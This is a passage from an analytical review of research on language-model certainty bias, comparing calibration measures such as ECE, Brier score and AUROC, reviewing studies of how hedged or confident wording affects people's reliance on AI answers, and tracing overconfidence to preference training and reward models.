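This is correct as a point about definitions, and the fifth model is enough to show it without an experiment. The experiment is meant to support a stronger claim, that repairing one kind of calibration leaves the other unrepaired. It can do so only if the higher temperature improved the calibration of these models on these questions. The appendix that describes the test gives no calibration figures from before or after the change, and it omits the models' names, the temperatures and the size of the remaining lean. The result would look the same if the higher temperature had repaired neither kind of calibration.

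There is also little reason to expect the best calibration at the maximum temperature. Developers who use temperature to calibrate a model look for the value at which its confidence matches its accuracy on test questions, and higher values make the model underconfident. A provider's maximum can also be too low to test the idea. If it were T = 1, choosing it would leave the model's probabilities unchanged instead of flattening them.

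The result is less surprising given how temperature works. Raising the temperature can shrink the preference for one token over another at a given step, but it can't reverse it. If "certain" is more probable than "unsure" at one temperature, it is more probable at every other.

A higher temperature can, however, reverse a preference for one class of words over another. Suppose a model could open with one strengthener, at a probability of 55%, or any of three weakeners, at 15% each. At T = 2, the strengthener's probability falls to 39% and the weakeners' combined probability rises to 61%. The models in the 2024 study used more kinds of weakeners than strengtheners, so a reversal was possible. None occurred, which is some evidence that their preference for strengtheners was more than slight.

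The same arithmetic applies to the study's main results, which came from a temperature of 0.3, because temperatures below 1 exaggerate a model's preferences. If a model had to choose between one strengthener and one weakener and favoured the strengthener by 55% to 45% at T = 1, it would favour it by about 66% to 34% at T = 0.3. Some of the published 6-point gap might therefore come from the temperature setting. Comparing gaps at several temperatures would show whether it does, and measuring ECE at each one would show whether wording and probabilities change independently.

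Certainty bias and calibration error could have a common cause even if they were independent of each other at every temperature. Preference training may damage the calibration of a model's probabilities and, separately, teach the model to avoid hedges. The test cannot show whether this happens.

### Weak points of ECE

Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions and states a confidence of 70% every time. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0. But its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC is 0.5. Matta and colleagues use this case to argue that calibration can't be the only criterion for judging confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces the distinction to the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg, who in 1983 separated a forecaster's calibration from what they called refinement.

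The Brier score does penalise the constant forecast. When every answer in a bin has the same confidence, and a is the overall accuracy, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first part, reliability, is a squared version of the calibration error. The second, resolution, measures how far the accuracies of the bins spread around the overall accuracy, and a larger spread improves the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on how often the model is right. Model 1 scores 0 − 0.058 + 0.148 = 0.09. A model with the same 82% accuracy that always stated 82% would have no resolution and score 0.148, although both models have an ECE of 0.

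*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) shows that this problem occurs in practice. The study used 842 questions to compare the confidence that Qwen2.5 models expressed through labels such as "CERTAIN" with the agreement among ten repeated answers. The labels had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models answered only 28% of these questions correctly, and the labels, once calibrated, mostly gave confidence values close to that average. They therefore scored well on ECE for much the same reason as the constant forecast.

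Training can also lower calibration error without making confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that subtracts the squared distance between its stated confidence and the outcome. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its answers among a few confidence values it used often until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two maths benchmarks than on the easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

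A model can also have good discrimination but poor calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found models whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor discrimination. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC, and subtracting that amount would correct them. The same adjustment can't make a model's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones if it didn't already.

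When a model's confidence discriminates poorly between correct and incorrect answers, withholding doubtful answers also discards many correct ones. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), AUROC for realistic factual questions usually lies between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Perfect calibration would not reduce that loss, because it doesn't change how the answers are ranked by confidence.

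ECE can also be deceptively low for an accurate model that is always highly confident, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns. In Groot and Valdenegro-Toro's maths test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both had a mean confidence of 99.8%. GPT-4's ECE was 7.2 points and GPT-3.5's was 74.8, almost entirely because GPT-4 solved 93% of the problems and GPT-3.5 solved 25%. GPT-4's lower ECE is therefore weak evidence that it could recognise its own mistakes.

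For the same reason, a good score on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Suppose a model answers 90% of geography questions and 50% of law questions correctly, and its stated confidence is 70% on both. If the test has equal numbers of each, the model's overall ECE is 0, even though it is 20 points underconfident on geography and 20 points overconfident on law. Matta and colleagues make the general point that calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. Difficulty matters especially, because overconfidence tends to be greatest on hard questions.

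#### Bins and sample size

The choice of bins can change the ECE even when the answers stay the same. If all of Model 2's answers were in one bin, its mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.5, and its ECE would drop from 0.40 to 0. Wide bins let opposite errors cancel before the formula takes absolute values. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, a classifier that estimated confidence from the models' internal activity had an ECE of 0.034 with 10 bins and 0.050 with 15. Its ECE was practically the same as that of the labels with 10 bins, but clearly higher with 15.

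Narrow bins contain few answers, so chance inflates expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a model is right half the time when it states 50% confidence. In a test with only ten such answers, its measured accuracy will differ from 50% by about 12 points on average, by chance alone. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about 1 point. Chance makes the model look overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, but these errors don't cancel because ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin.

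*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the bias in ECE is worst for perfectly calibrated models. These models have no real calibration error, so any ECE measured for them is noise. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that this bias is smaller for more accurate models, which gives them a small unearned advantage in comparisons.

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro used 100 questions per task and ten bins, so some of their smaller figures may be mostly noise. Chance alone could easily produce an ECE as large as GPT-3.5's 3.55 points on the positive-or-negative task. Their larger figures, such as 74.8 points, are too large to be mostly noise.

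Bins that each hold the same number of answers give more accurate estimates than bins of equal width. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses another method, adding bins for as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Neither method helps much when a model uses only two or three confidence levels, as models often do.

### Turning words into numbers

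Calculating ECE from wording requires assigning a number to every phrase, and the result can depend heavily on the numbers chosen. If a weakener were assigned 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same answers from Model 4 would go from severely underconfident (ECE 0.36) to perfectly calibrated (ECE 0), while Model 1's ECE would rise from 0 to 0.04.

There is a reasonable case for 0.5, because the 0.1 reflects how often people relied on hedged answers, which is not an estimate of probability. Someone who thinks a hedged answer has an even chance of being right may still prefer to look it up. On a question with four options, a model that picks the option it considers most likely should have a confidence of at least 0.25, so 0.1 is too low. The 0.9 is also an average. In the 2024 study, reliance on individual strengtheners ranged from 84% for "undoubtedly" to 100% for "I know".

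*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) represents each phrase as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number, because a person who says "high confidence" may mean anything from 80% to 100%, and different people attach different ranges to the same phrase. "Maybe", for example, could be a symmetrical distribution centred on 0.5. With five equal bins, about 30% of each "maybe" would count towards the middle bin, 25% towards each of its neighbours and 10% towards each of the outer two. The rest of the ECE calculation is unchanged, with these fractions in place of whole answers. Splitting answers this way also makes the result less sensitive to the number of bins.

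The spread of probabilities assigned to a phrase depends on whose understanding of it is used. Wang, Lam and colleagues tried spreads based on a survey of people and spreads that GPT-4o supplied for its own list of phrases. Models appeared better calibrated with GPT-4o's list. With 12 phrases from GPT-4o, its ECE on science questions was 0.07, compared with 0.18 when it stated a probability. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the figures were 0.22 and 0.52. But if GPT-4o's spread for a phrase such as "likely" differs from what readers understand by it, a model can be well calibrated by that spread and still mislead them.

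A model may also have no stable level of confidence for its words to express. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. They had set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating these as measures of the same thing. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, and slightly negative between numbers and choices.

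The models could answer or pass, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering therefore scores better than passing on average only if the chance of being right is above two-thirds. When the models had stated a confidence of 90 or more, they still passed 26.8% of the time. For small models like these, with at most 7 billion parameters, no table of phrases and numbers could recover a single underlying confidence, though larger models may be more consistent.

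Measures that don't need numerical confidence avoid part of this difficulty. AUROC only requires answers to be ranked by confidence, as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. People agree more about the order of phrases such as "maybe" and "I'm certain" than about the probability each one expresses. The strengthener-weakener gap and the confident error rate require only categories. All but the strengthener-weakener gap still require each answer to be marked right or wrong.

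### Which measure answers which question

The signed gap calculated from wording comes closest to the definition of certainty bias, but it is only as reliable as the numbers assigned to that wording. If there is no way of assigning them that readers would accept, the best substitute is to report the strengthener-weakener gap and the confident error rate together, alongside overall accuracy. Reporting both measures separates all three models, because the strengthener-weakener gap alone can't distinguish Model 1 from Model 3 and the confident error rate alone can't distinguish Model 2 from Model 3.

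| Question | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Do strengtheners outnumber weakeners? | Strengthener-weakener gap | Whether the answers are right, and all plain statements |
| How often is the model wrong when it sounds certain? | Confident error rate | How often it sounds certain |
| Is confidence too high or too low on average? | Signed confidence gap | Errors that cancel out |
| How far is confidence from accuracy at each level? | ECE | Direction, and whether confidence separates right from wrong |
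| Do right answers get more confidence than wrong ones? | AUROC | Whether the confidence levels match accuracy |
| Which of several confidence estimates for the same answers is best overall? | Brier score | Direction, and whether calibration or discrimination made the difference |

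## What readers do with confident answers

Certainty bias does harm only if readers act on it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether they do with a trivia game. Players saw a question such as "What is the capital of Palau?" and a reply from an AI agent called Marvin, and could either rely on the reply or look the answer up later. The researchers used the capitals that users of the quiz website Sporcle find hardest, so that players would have to judge Marvin by its wording.

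In the control version, 25 participants each saw 106 questions with only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", and never the answer itself. Most of the openings were phrases that the nine models in the study had produced often. Participants relied on 89.4% of strengtheners, 86.3% of plain statements and 9.5% of weakeners. They were much less consistent about the phrases in between:

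| Opening | Reliance rate |
|---|---|
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I'm somewhat confident it's" | 36% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly certain it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |

"Probable" and "likely" mean nearly the same thing but are 44 points apart. Some of that gap is chance, since each participant counts for 4 points and a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the table's exact order of phrases is unreliable. The table does show that people disagree about the phrases, since about half the participants (52%) relied on "I'm pretty sure".

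The 9.5% figure for weakeners mostly reflects phrases that express strong doubt. The researchers added "maybe it's" to many of the models' phrases to turn them into openings, and this produced double hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". A lighter hedge such as "I think" put off far fewer people.

### Silence counts as confidence

Readers accepted plain statements almost as often as those marked "I'm certain", rather than treating them as neutral and checking some of them. This result matters most for everyday use, because the 2023 models rarely added a marker of certainty or uncertainty unless a prompt asked for one. Answers that omit uncertainty therefore have nearly the same effect on readers as answers that express certainty, so omitting it counts as a form of certainty bias.

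The control version may exaggerate this effect. Its plain statements appeared among dozens of openings that expressed doubt, so a participant could reasonably take the lack of a hedge as a good sign. A reader learns much less from the lack of a hedge in a conversation where nearly every answer is plain.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people ordinary explanations written by three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Readers tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. The size of the overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right, so a reader who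 expected their usual accuracy would have guessed too high.

### What players learned from Marvin's mistakes

In the other three versions of the trivia game, players saw Marvin's full answers and learned after each round whether they had decided well. Players who relied on Marvin gained a point if the answer was right and lost a point if it was wrong, while those who looked the answer up scored zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, relying on it gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so a player should rely on it whenever p is above one half. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on him and always looking the answer up would both give a final score of zero.

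Each version had 25 new participants and lasted 50 rounds. In the calibrated version, right answers came with strengtheners and wrong ones with weakeners. Participants made the right decision 97% of the time. In the first 20 rounds, they relied on 94% of answers with strengtheners and 7% of answers with weakeners. In the remaining 30 rounds, those figures were 99% and about 1%.

In the first 20 rounds, the overconfident version added expressions of certainty to five wrong answers, and the underconfident version added expressions of doubt to five right ones. In the last 30 rounds of both versions, the wording matched whether the answers were right.

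| Version | Right decisions, first 20 rounds | Right decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

The early scores are less alarming than they look. Five of the 20 answers were misleading, so a player who always followed the wording would decide correctly 75% of the time, and players in the overconfident version did about that well. Zhou and colleagues call them overreliant because they accepted 73% of the wrong answers that came with strengtheners. But two-thirds of the answers with strengtheners were right in those rounds, so relying on all of them was reasonable for anyone who could not tell which were wrong.

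In the last 30 rounds, players who had started with an underconfident Marvin recovered completely and matched the calibrated version. Players who had started with an overconfident Marvin did not fully recover, although Marvin's wording had become perfectly reliable. By then, their main problem was probably that they trusted Marvin too little. If those 30 rounds contained 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, their score of 86% means about four bad decisions per player. They relied on 9% of the answers with weakeners, which would explain only one or two of the four. In the others, they must have looked up correct answers that Marvin had given with confidence.

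The researchers also conclude that false confidence changed how players read hedges, because reliance on weakeners was 9% in this version and 3% in the control. But their own table gives 9.5% for the control, which would mean almost no change. The 3% is closer to the average for the calibrated version, so the finding may hold when the two versions are compared.

These results come from small groups, so a few people could have produced the lasting damage. A player who gave up on Marvin and looked everything up would score 50% in the last 30 rounds. Six such players out of 25, with everyone else at 98%, would bring the average down to about 86%. The same average could also come from every player losing a little trust, which would be a different finding.

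The researchers also removed the 20% of participants with the lowest scores, to exclude people who were not playing seriously. But a player who had stopped trusting Marvin would also score badly, so the filter probably makes calibrated wording look easier to use than it is, and it may hide some of the harm from overconfidence.

The task was also artificial. Pay did not depend on the score, looking up an answer took no effort, and participants had no personal reason to care about questions such as the capital of Palau. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) contrasts such experiments, which establish the effect of a cue under controlled conditions, with real conversations, where users meet many cues at once. However, transcripts of real conversations record what users type next but mostly not what they believe or decide.

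### The same phrase from different agents

*Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, shows that the rate at which people rely on a given phrase varies. The researchers ran three experiments with 50 participants each, again showing only the openings of replies. Every participant played with more than one agent, so the researchers could compare how the same person treated different agents.

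In one experiment, a confident agent used strengtheners and middling phrases, while a hesitant agent used middling phrases and weakeners. Participants relied on the confident agent's middling phrases 52% of the time and the hesitant agent's 57% of the time, according to the paper's table (its text gives 49% and 54%). "I'm pretty sure" sounds weaker from an agent that usually says "I'm certain" than from one that usually says "maybe". A model's wording could therefore match its accuracy well and still mislead readers who are used to a different model.

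Participants also rated the hesitant agent as less competent than the confident one, at 2.45 out of 5 compared with 3.35, and only 40% were willing to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident agent. They never saw whether either agent was right. A developer that trained its model to hedge more could therefore lose users even if the hedges were accurate.

Subject matter had an effect of similar size. People relied on middling phrases about 59% of the time for college mathematics and 50% for law. They relied on weakeners 15% of the time for mathematics and 7% for law. The researchers suggest that people still think of computers as machines that are good at calculation.

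Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by 1.7 points on average, less than the paper's abstract might suggest. The abstract's figure of 30% compares participants who formed different opinions of the agent's competence, so it is a correlation and does not measure the effect of greetings.

### Readers in five languages

All the participants in these games were in the United States, and all the phrases were English. Rathi and colleagues extended the research to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, studying both the models' wording and the readers' response. They gave GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1 models the same exam questions in each language, with sample phrases collected from speakers of that language.

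GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 15% of the time on average:

| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a usable marker | 29% | 89% | 55% | 77% | 23% |
| Wrong overall | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| Wrong when strongly worded | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Reliance on strengtheners | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% | not tested |
| Overreliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% | not tested |

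Strong wording was some sign of a better answer from GPT-4o in every language, but not from the Llama models. The Llama models' confident error rates closely follow their overall error rates in all four languages with published figures. The 8B model got only 23% of the German questions right, slightly fewer than it would have got by guessing, and both its error rates were about 77%, so its high confident error rate in German mainly reflects how badly it did on the test. The paper also gives averages of 39% and 49% for the larger and smaller Llama models, but these are too low to be simple averages across languages.

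Wording differed between languages much more than error rates did, from mostly strong in Mandarin to mostly weak in Japanese. In French, 91% of GPT-4o's answers with a marker had moderate or strong wording. For all five languages, the researchers dropped every answer that did not follow the format and include a marker, which removed 71% of GPT-4o's English answers and 77% of its Mandarin ones. Readers see an answer without a marker as a plain statement, and participants in this study relied on plain statements even more than on strengtheners.

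To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person played the capital-city game for 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. This design separates the effect of a language from differences between the people who speak it. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it.

Japanese differed most from English. The same people relied more on strong, moderate and weak phrases when they read them in Japanese. The researchers attribute this to Japanese speakers hedging routinely, which makes a hedge weaker evidence that the speaker is unsure. French and German differed little from English for weak and moderate phrases.

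Part of the Japanese result may come from which phrases counted as weak. GPT-4o's most frequent Japanese weakeners were variants of "I think it is X", whereas the English ones included "It could be X" and "It might be X". In the 2024 control game, English speakers relied on "I think it's" 44% of the time and on "It could be" 8% of the time. People might therefore rely more on the Japanese weakeners because those phrases express less doubt.

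Reliance also varied between studies in the same language. The bilingual participants relied on 66% of English strengtheners, compared with 89% in the 2024 control game. The studies used different people and phrases, so neither figure necessarily applies to readers in general.

#### Overreliance risk

Confident errors do no damage if readers ignore them, and readers who accept every confident answer come to no harm if the answers are right. Rathi and colleagues combine the two rates into one measure:

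overreliance risk = p(rely | strengthener) × p(wrong | strengthener)

For GPT-4o in English, this risk is 0.663 × 0.113 = 0.075, or 7.5%. If the model gives 1,000 answers with strengtheners, readers would be expected to accept about 75 wrong ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the risk ranges from 25% in English to 55% in Japanese.

Multiplying the error rate by the reliance rate assumes that readers accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. This was true in the game, where players never saw the answers, but someone who knows the subject would catch some of the errors. The two rates also come from different material, the error rate from exam questions and the reliance rate from questions about capitals.

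The measure covers only answers that contain a strengthener, so estimating the risk of a typical answer requires multiplying it by the share of answers with strengtheners. Among GPT-4o's answers with a marker, 42% had strengtheners in English and 53% in German, which gives a risk of 0.42 × 7.5% = 3.1% for English and 0.53 × 9.6% = 5.1% for German. In Japanese, 59% of those answers had weak wording, so at most 41% could have had strengtheners, and the risk is at most 0.41 × 11.7% = 4.8%. German therefore has a higher risk per answer than Japanese, even though Japanese has the highest risk per strengthener.

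This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that extra hedging in Japanese does not make readers safer because they discount it. The published risk figures cannot establish this. If fewer than about 27% of GPT-4o's marked Japanese answers had strengtheners, the risk from strengtheners would be lower per answer than in English. The conclusion could still be right, because Japanese readers also accept more hedged answers, and some of those are wrong. A complete figure would add up the risk over every kind of wording k, including plain statements:

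risk per answer = Σₖ p(k) × p(wrong | k) × p(rely | k)

### Hedges when readers can search

Players in the trivia games could only say that they would look something up, but participants in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) could do so. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong.

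One group saw AI answers without hedges. A second saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." on half the answers, and a third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like...". A fourth group saw no AI answers. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
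|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased the number of correct answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's not clear", produced smaller changes that were not significant. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results do not establish that models should prefer first-person hedges.

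People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 85% of unhedged answers and 71% of hedged ones, a significant difference. Among people who saw first-person hedges, the figures were 79% and 73%, and the difference was not significant.

One possible explanation for both sets of results is that an impersonal hedge warns readers mainly about the answer it is attached to, while a first-person hedge makes them more careful with the whole system. When the AI was wrong but did not hedge, participants who had seen first-person hedges on other answers were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for both the impersonal group and people who saw no hedges. In their comments, 21% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to limitations of the system itself, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system in future. However,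 the accuracy figures come from an exploratory analysis, so this explanation needs its own test.

Randomly placed hedges helped because participants had a better source to turn to. Of those who saw no AI answers, 93% said they had searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers without hedges. Hedges made people more willing to look beyond the AI's answers, which helped because half of those answers were wrong. With a more accurate AI, random hedges would lead people away from more good answers and could do more harm than good.

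The group without AI was the most accurate, though again this depends on how often the AI was wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested participants on six film questions chosen to be hard for people and likely to make a language model invent an answer. Access to AI advice made participants less willing to admit that they did not know, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. Paying people more for accuracy may therefore not remove their tendency to accept an AI's answer.

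### Hedges in the right places

Readers who cannot check a model's answers themselves need it to hedge on the ones that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model selects and places it. The person usually cannot see which piece the model has picked. The researchers showed recorded moves to 210 people and asked them whether the model had chosen the intended piece and what they would do next.

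With the model's original messages, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones better than chance. The model often repeated the person's vague description, which sounded like agreement. The researchers then rewrote the messages to describe the chosen piece precisely and added hedges to the wrong moves only. With the rewritten messages, people accepted 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of right ones.

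The researchers knew which moves were wrong, so they could place hedges better than any deployed model could. In another version, they based the hedges on the model's stated uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at identifying errors (an AUROC of about 0.55). People took these hedges just as seriously but made no better decisions. Simply teaching a model to hedge more is therefore risky, because readers respond to hedges whether or not they are in the right place.

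Steyvers and colleagues had more success with a model's own confidence. They compared explanations that opened with low, medium or high certainty, then worked out the effect of matching each answer's wording to the model's token probabilities. With matched wording, readers' confidence was closer to the model's, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This probably worked better than it did with the puzzle because token probabilities can separate right answers from wrong ones reasonably well on exam and trivia questions, so the wording gave readers useful information.

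Even an accurate uncertainty signal can fail if its display prompts the wrong response. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing uncertainty at different levels of detail. Showing it for individual tokens made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Showing it for relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the displayed uncertainty instead of checking other sources, although a warning is meant to prompt such checks.

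## Where the preference for certainty comes from

A model could pick up confident wording from the text it learns to imitate, the people who compare its answers, the reward model trained on those comparisons, or the tests developers use to measure progress. Zhou and colleagues traced it to preference training, where the people comparing answers were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Later studies support much of this account, but the evidence for some parts is still weak.

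### What the training text contains

A model that copied people who answer questions online would hedge often. The Pile, a popular collection of pretraining text, includes text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto counted four phrases in that part of the collection.

| Phrases | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
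| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People asking for help on these sites sound surer than the people helping them. The hesitant phrases are about four times as common as the confident ones in answers, while the confident phrases are slightly more common in questions.

Many of these phrases have little to do with how sure the writer is. In a sample of posts, the researchers found questions with lines such as "I'm sure it's a simple error", where the writer is admitting ignorance. In answers, "I think" often softened an instruction, as in "I think this should work for you". A model trained on such text learns "I think" partly as a form of politeness.

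The counts may also explain a surprising result from the same paper's main experiment. The researchers added 50 different phrases to trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of Belarus? I'm sure it's...", and had GPT-3 complete the sentence. Averaged over four sets of questions, completions were right 40% of the time after phrases expressing certainty (strengtheners) and 47% after phrases expressing uncertainty (weakeners). The researchers had expected confident phrases to help, if phrasing made any difference. On one set, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Factive verbs such as "realize" accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. The effect was smaller in GPT-4, which was right 79% of the time after boosters and 82% after hedges.

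If confident phrases mostly occur in questions, adding one may make the text look less like the start of an answer. The researchers ruled out the simpler explanation that accuracy depends on how unusual a phrase is, because the two had almost no correlation (−0.03). But they did not test their own explanation directly by retraining a model on text that uses confident phrases differently.

Strengtheners were associated with worse answers in this experiment but with better answers in the 2024 study. The results are compatible because the models in the 2024 study chose the phrases themselves, so they could use more strengtheners on questions they were likely to get right.

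Pretraining text therefore seems a poor explanation for a surplus of strengtheners, but it may better explain why models state claims without marking certainty or doubt. Even in Stack Exchange answers, the two hesitant phrases together appear only once in about 2,300 words, so a model that imitated those answers might leave most of its claims unmarked. Four phrases from one source are too little evidence to be sure, since people hedge in many other ways.

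### Before and after preference training

To find out when models start to favour strengtheners, Zhou and colleagues gave the prompts from their main experiment to models at different stages of training. They tested a base model (davinci), an instruction-tuned model (text-davinci-002) and a preference-trained model (text-davinci-003) from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, and compared the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2. The base and instruction-tuned models produced more weakeners than strengtheners, while the preference-trained models did the opposite.

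This fits the idea that preference training causes the lean toward certainty, but the evidence is limited. The LLaMA-2 chat models went through both instruction tuning and preference training, so their results don't separate the effects of the two. Only the comparison between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 isolates preference training, and even there the developer may have changed other things between releases. Preference training also didn't reverse the pattern in every model, since the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model still used more weakeners.

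Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so when a prompt asks for "a hedge or a booster", they may produce text that doesn't comment on the answer. The comparison also leaves out plain statements, so it doesn't show whether preference training made the models more likely to answer with neither a hedge nor a booster.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made a cleaner comparison, though of confidence expressed in numbers instead of words. They tested two public models before and after preference training, asking each version to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after every answer. The ratings were spread out before preference training but clustered at the top of the scale afterwards on all six question sets.

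One of the two pairs used a reward model and reinforcement learning. The other used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Both had the same effect, so the cause is probably the preference data, or something else the two methods share, rather than a quirk of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

### What the raters chose

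A reward model shows more directly what preference training encourages. Zhou and colleagues tested one from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They paired questions of the form "What is the capital of...?" with responses that contained only an opening, such as "I think it's". The 183 pairs used 30 openings. The table lists the average scores alongside the reliance rates from the control version of the trivia game.

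| Opening | Reward score | Reliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthener | 0.82 | 89% |
| Weakener | −1.86 | 9.5% |

Readers relied on strengtheners and plain statements about equally, but the reward model scored strengtheners far lower. The drop from a plain statement to a strengthener (3.2 points) is larger than the drop from a strengthener to a weakener (2.7 points). Zhou and colleagues describe the reward model as biased towards certainty, but a bias against both strengtheners and weakeners, especially weakeners, would fit the scores better.

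The researchers then looked for the source of these scores in four preference datasets that OpenAssistant had used to train the reward model. Each entry in such a dataset pairs a chosen text with a rejected one. The researchers expected more strengtheners among the chosen texts, and found the opposite:

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| With a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| With a weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% |

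In direct comparisons, plain texts won 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. Texts with weakeners won 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators "don't have a bias for certainty" but are biased against weakeners. If anything, training on these data should make a model slightly less likely to add "I'm certain" to a plain statement.

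#### How small differences became large ones

The preferences in the datasets are slight. If wording made no difference, half of the texts with a given type of marker would be chosen. About 47% of texts with weakeners and 48% of those with strengtheners were chosen.

The reward model's scores imply much stronger preferences. Developers usually train a reward model so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would choose one response over the other:

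p(choose 1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If the OpenAssistant model follows this convention, its average scores imply that people would choose a plain statement over a strengthener 96% of the time, and a strengthener over a weakener 94% of the time. In the datasets, the more often preferred option in these comparisons was ahead by only 8% or 9%.

Training may have exaggerated a weak pattern, but the test is another possible cause. People rarely compare responses that stop after "I think it's", so the reward model had probably seen few examples like them. Its scores for such fragments may not show how it would score complete answers.

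#### Is it a bias?

Comparing chosen and rejected texts doesn't hold their content constant. People may reject a text that says "I'm not sure" because it is wrong or doesn't answer the question, rather than because it hedges.

The 2024 study's own accuracy figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose a rater compares an answer that has a strengthener with one that has a weakener, and the two have a 53% and a 32% chance of being right. The rater ignores the wording, picks the right answer if only one is right, and otherwise tosses a coin. The answer with the strengthener would then win about 60% of the time:

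0.53 × 0.68 + ½ × (0.53 × 0.32 + 0.47 × 0.68) ≈ 0.60

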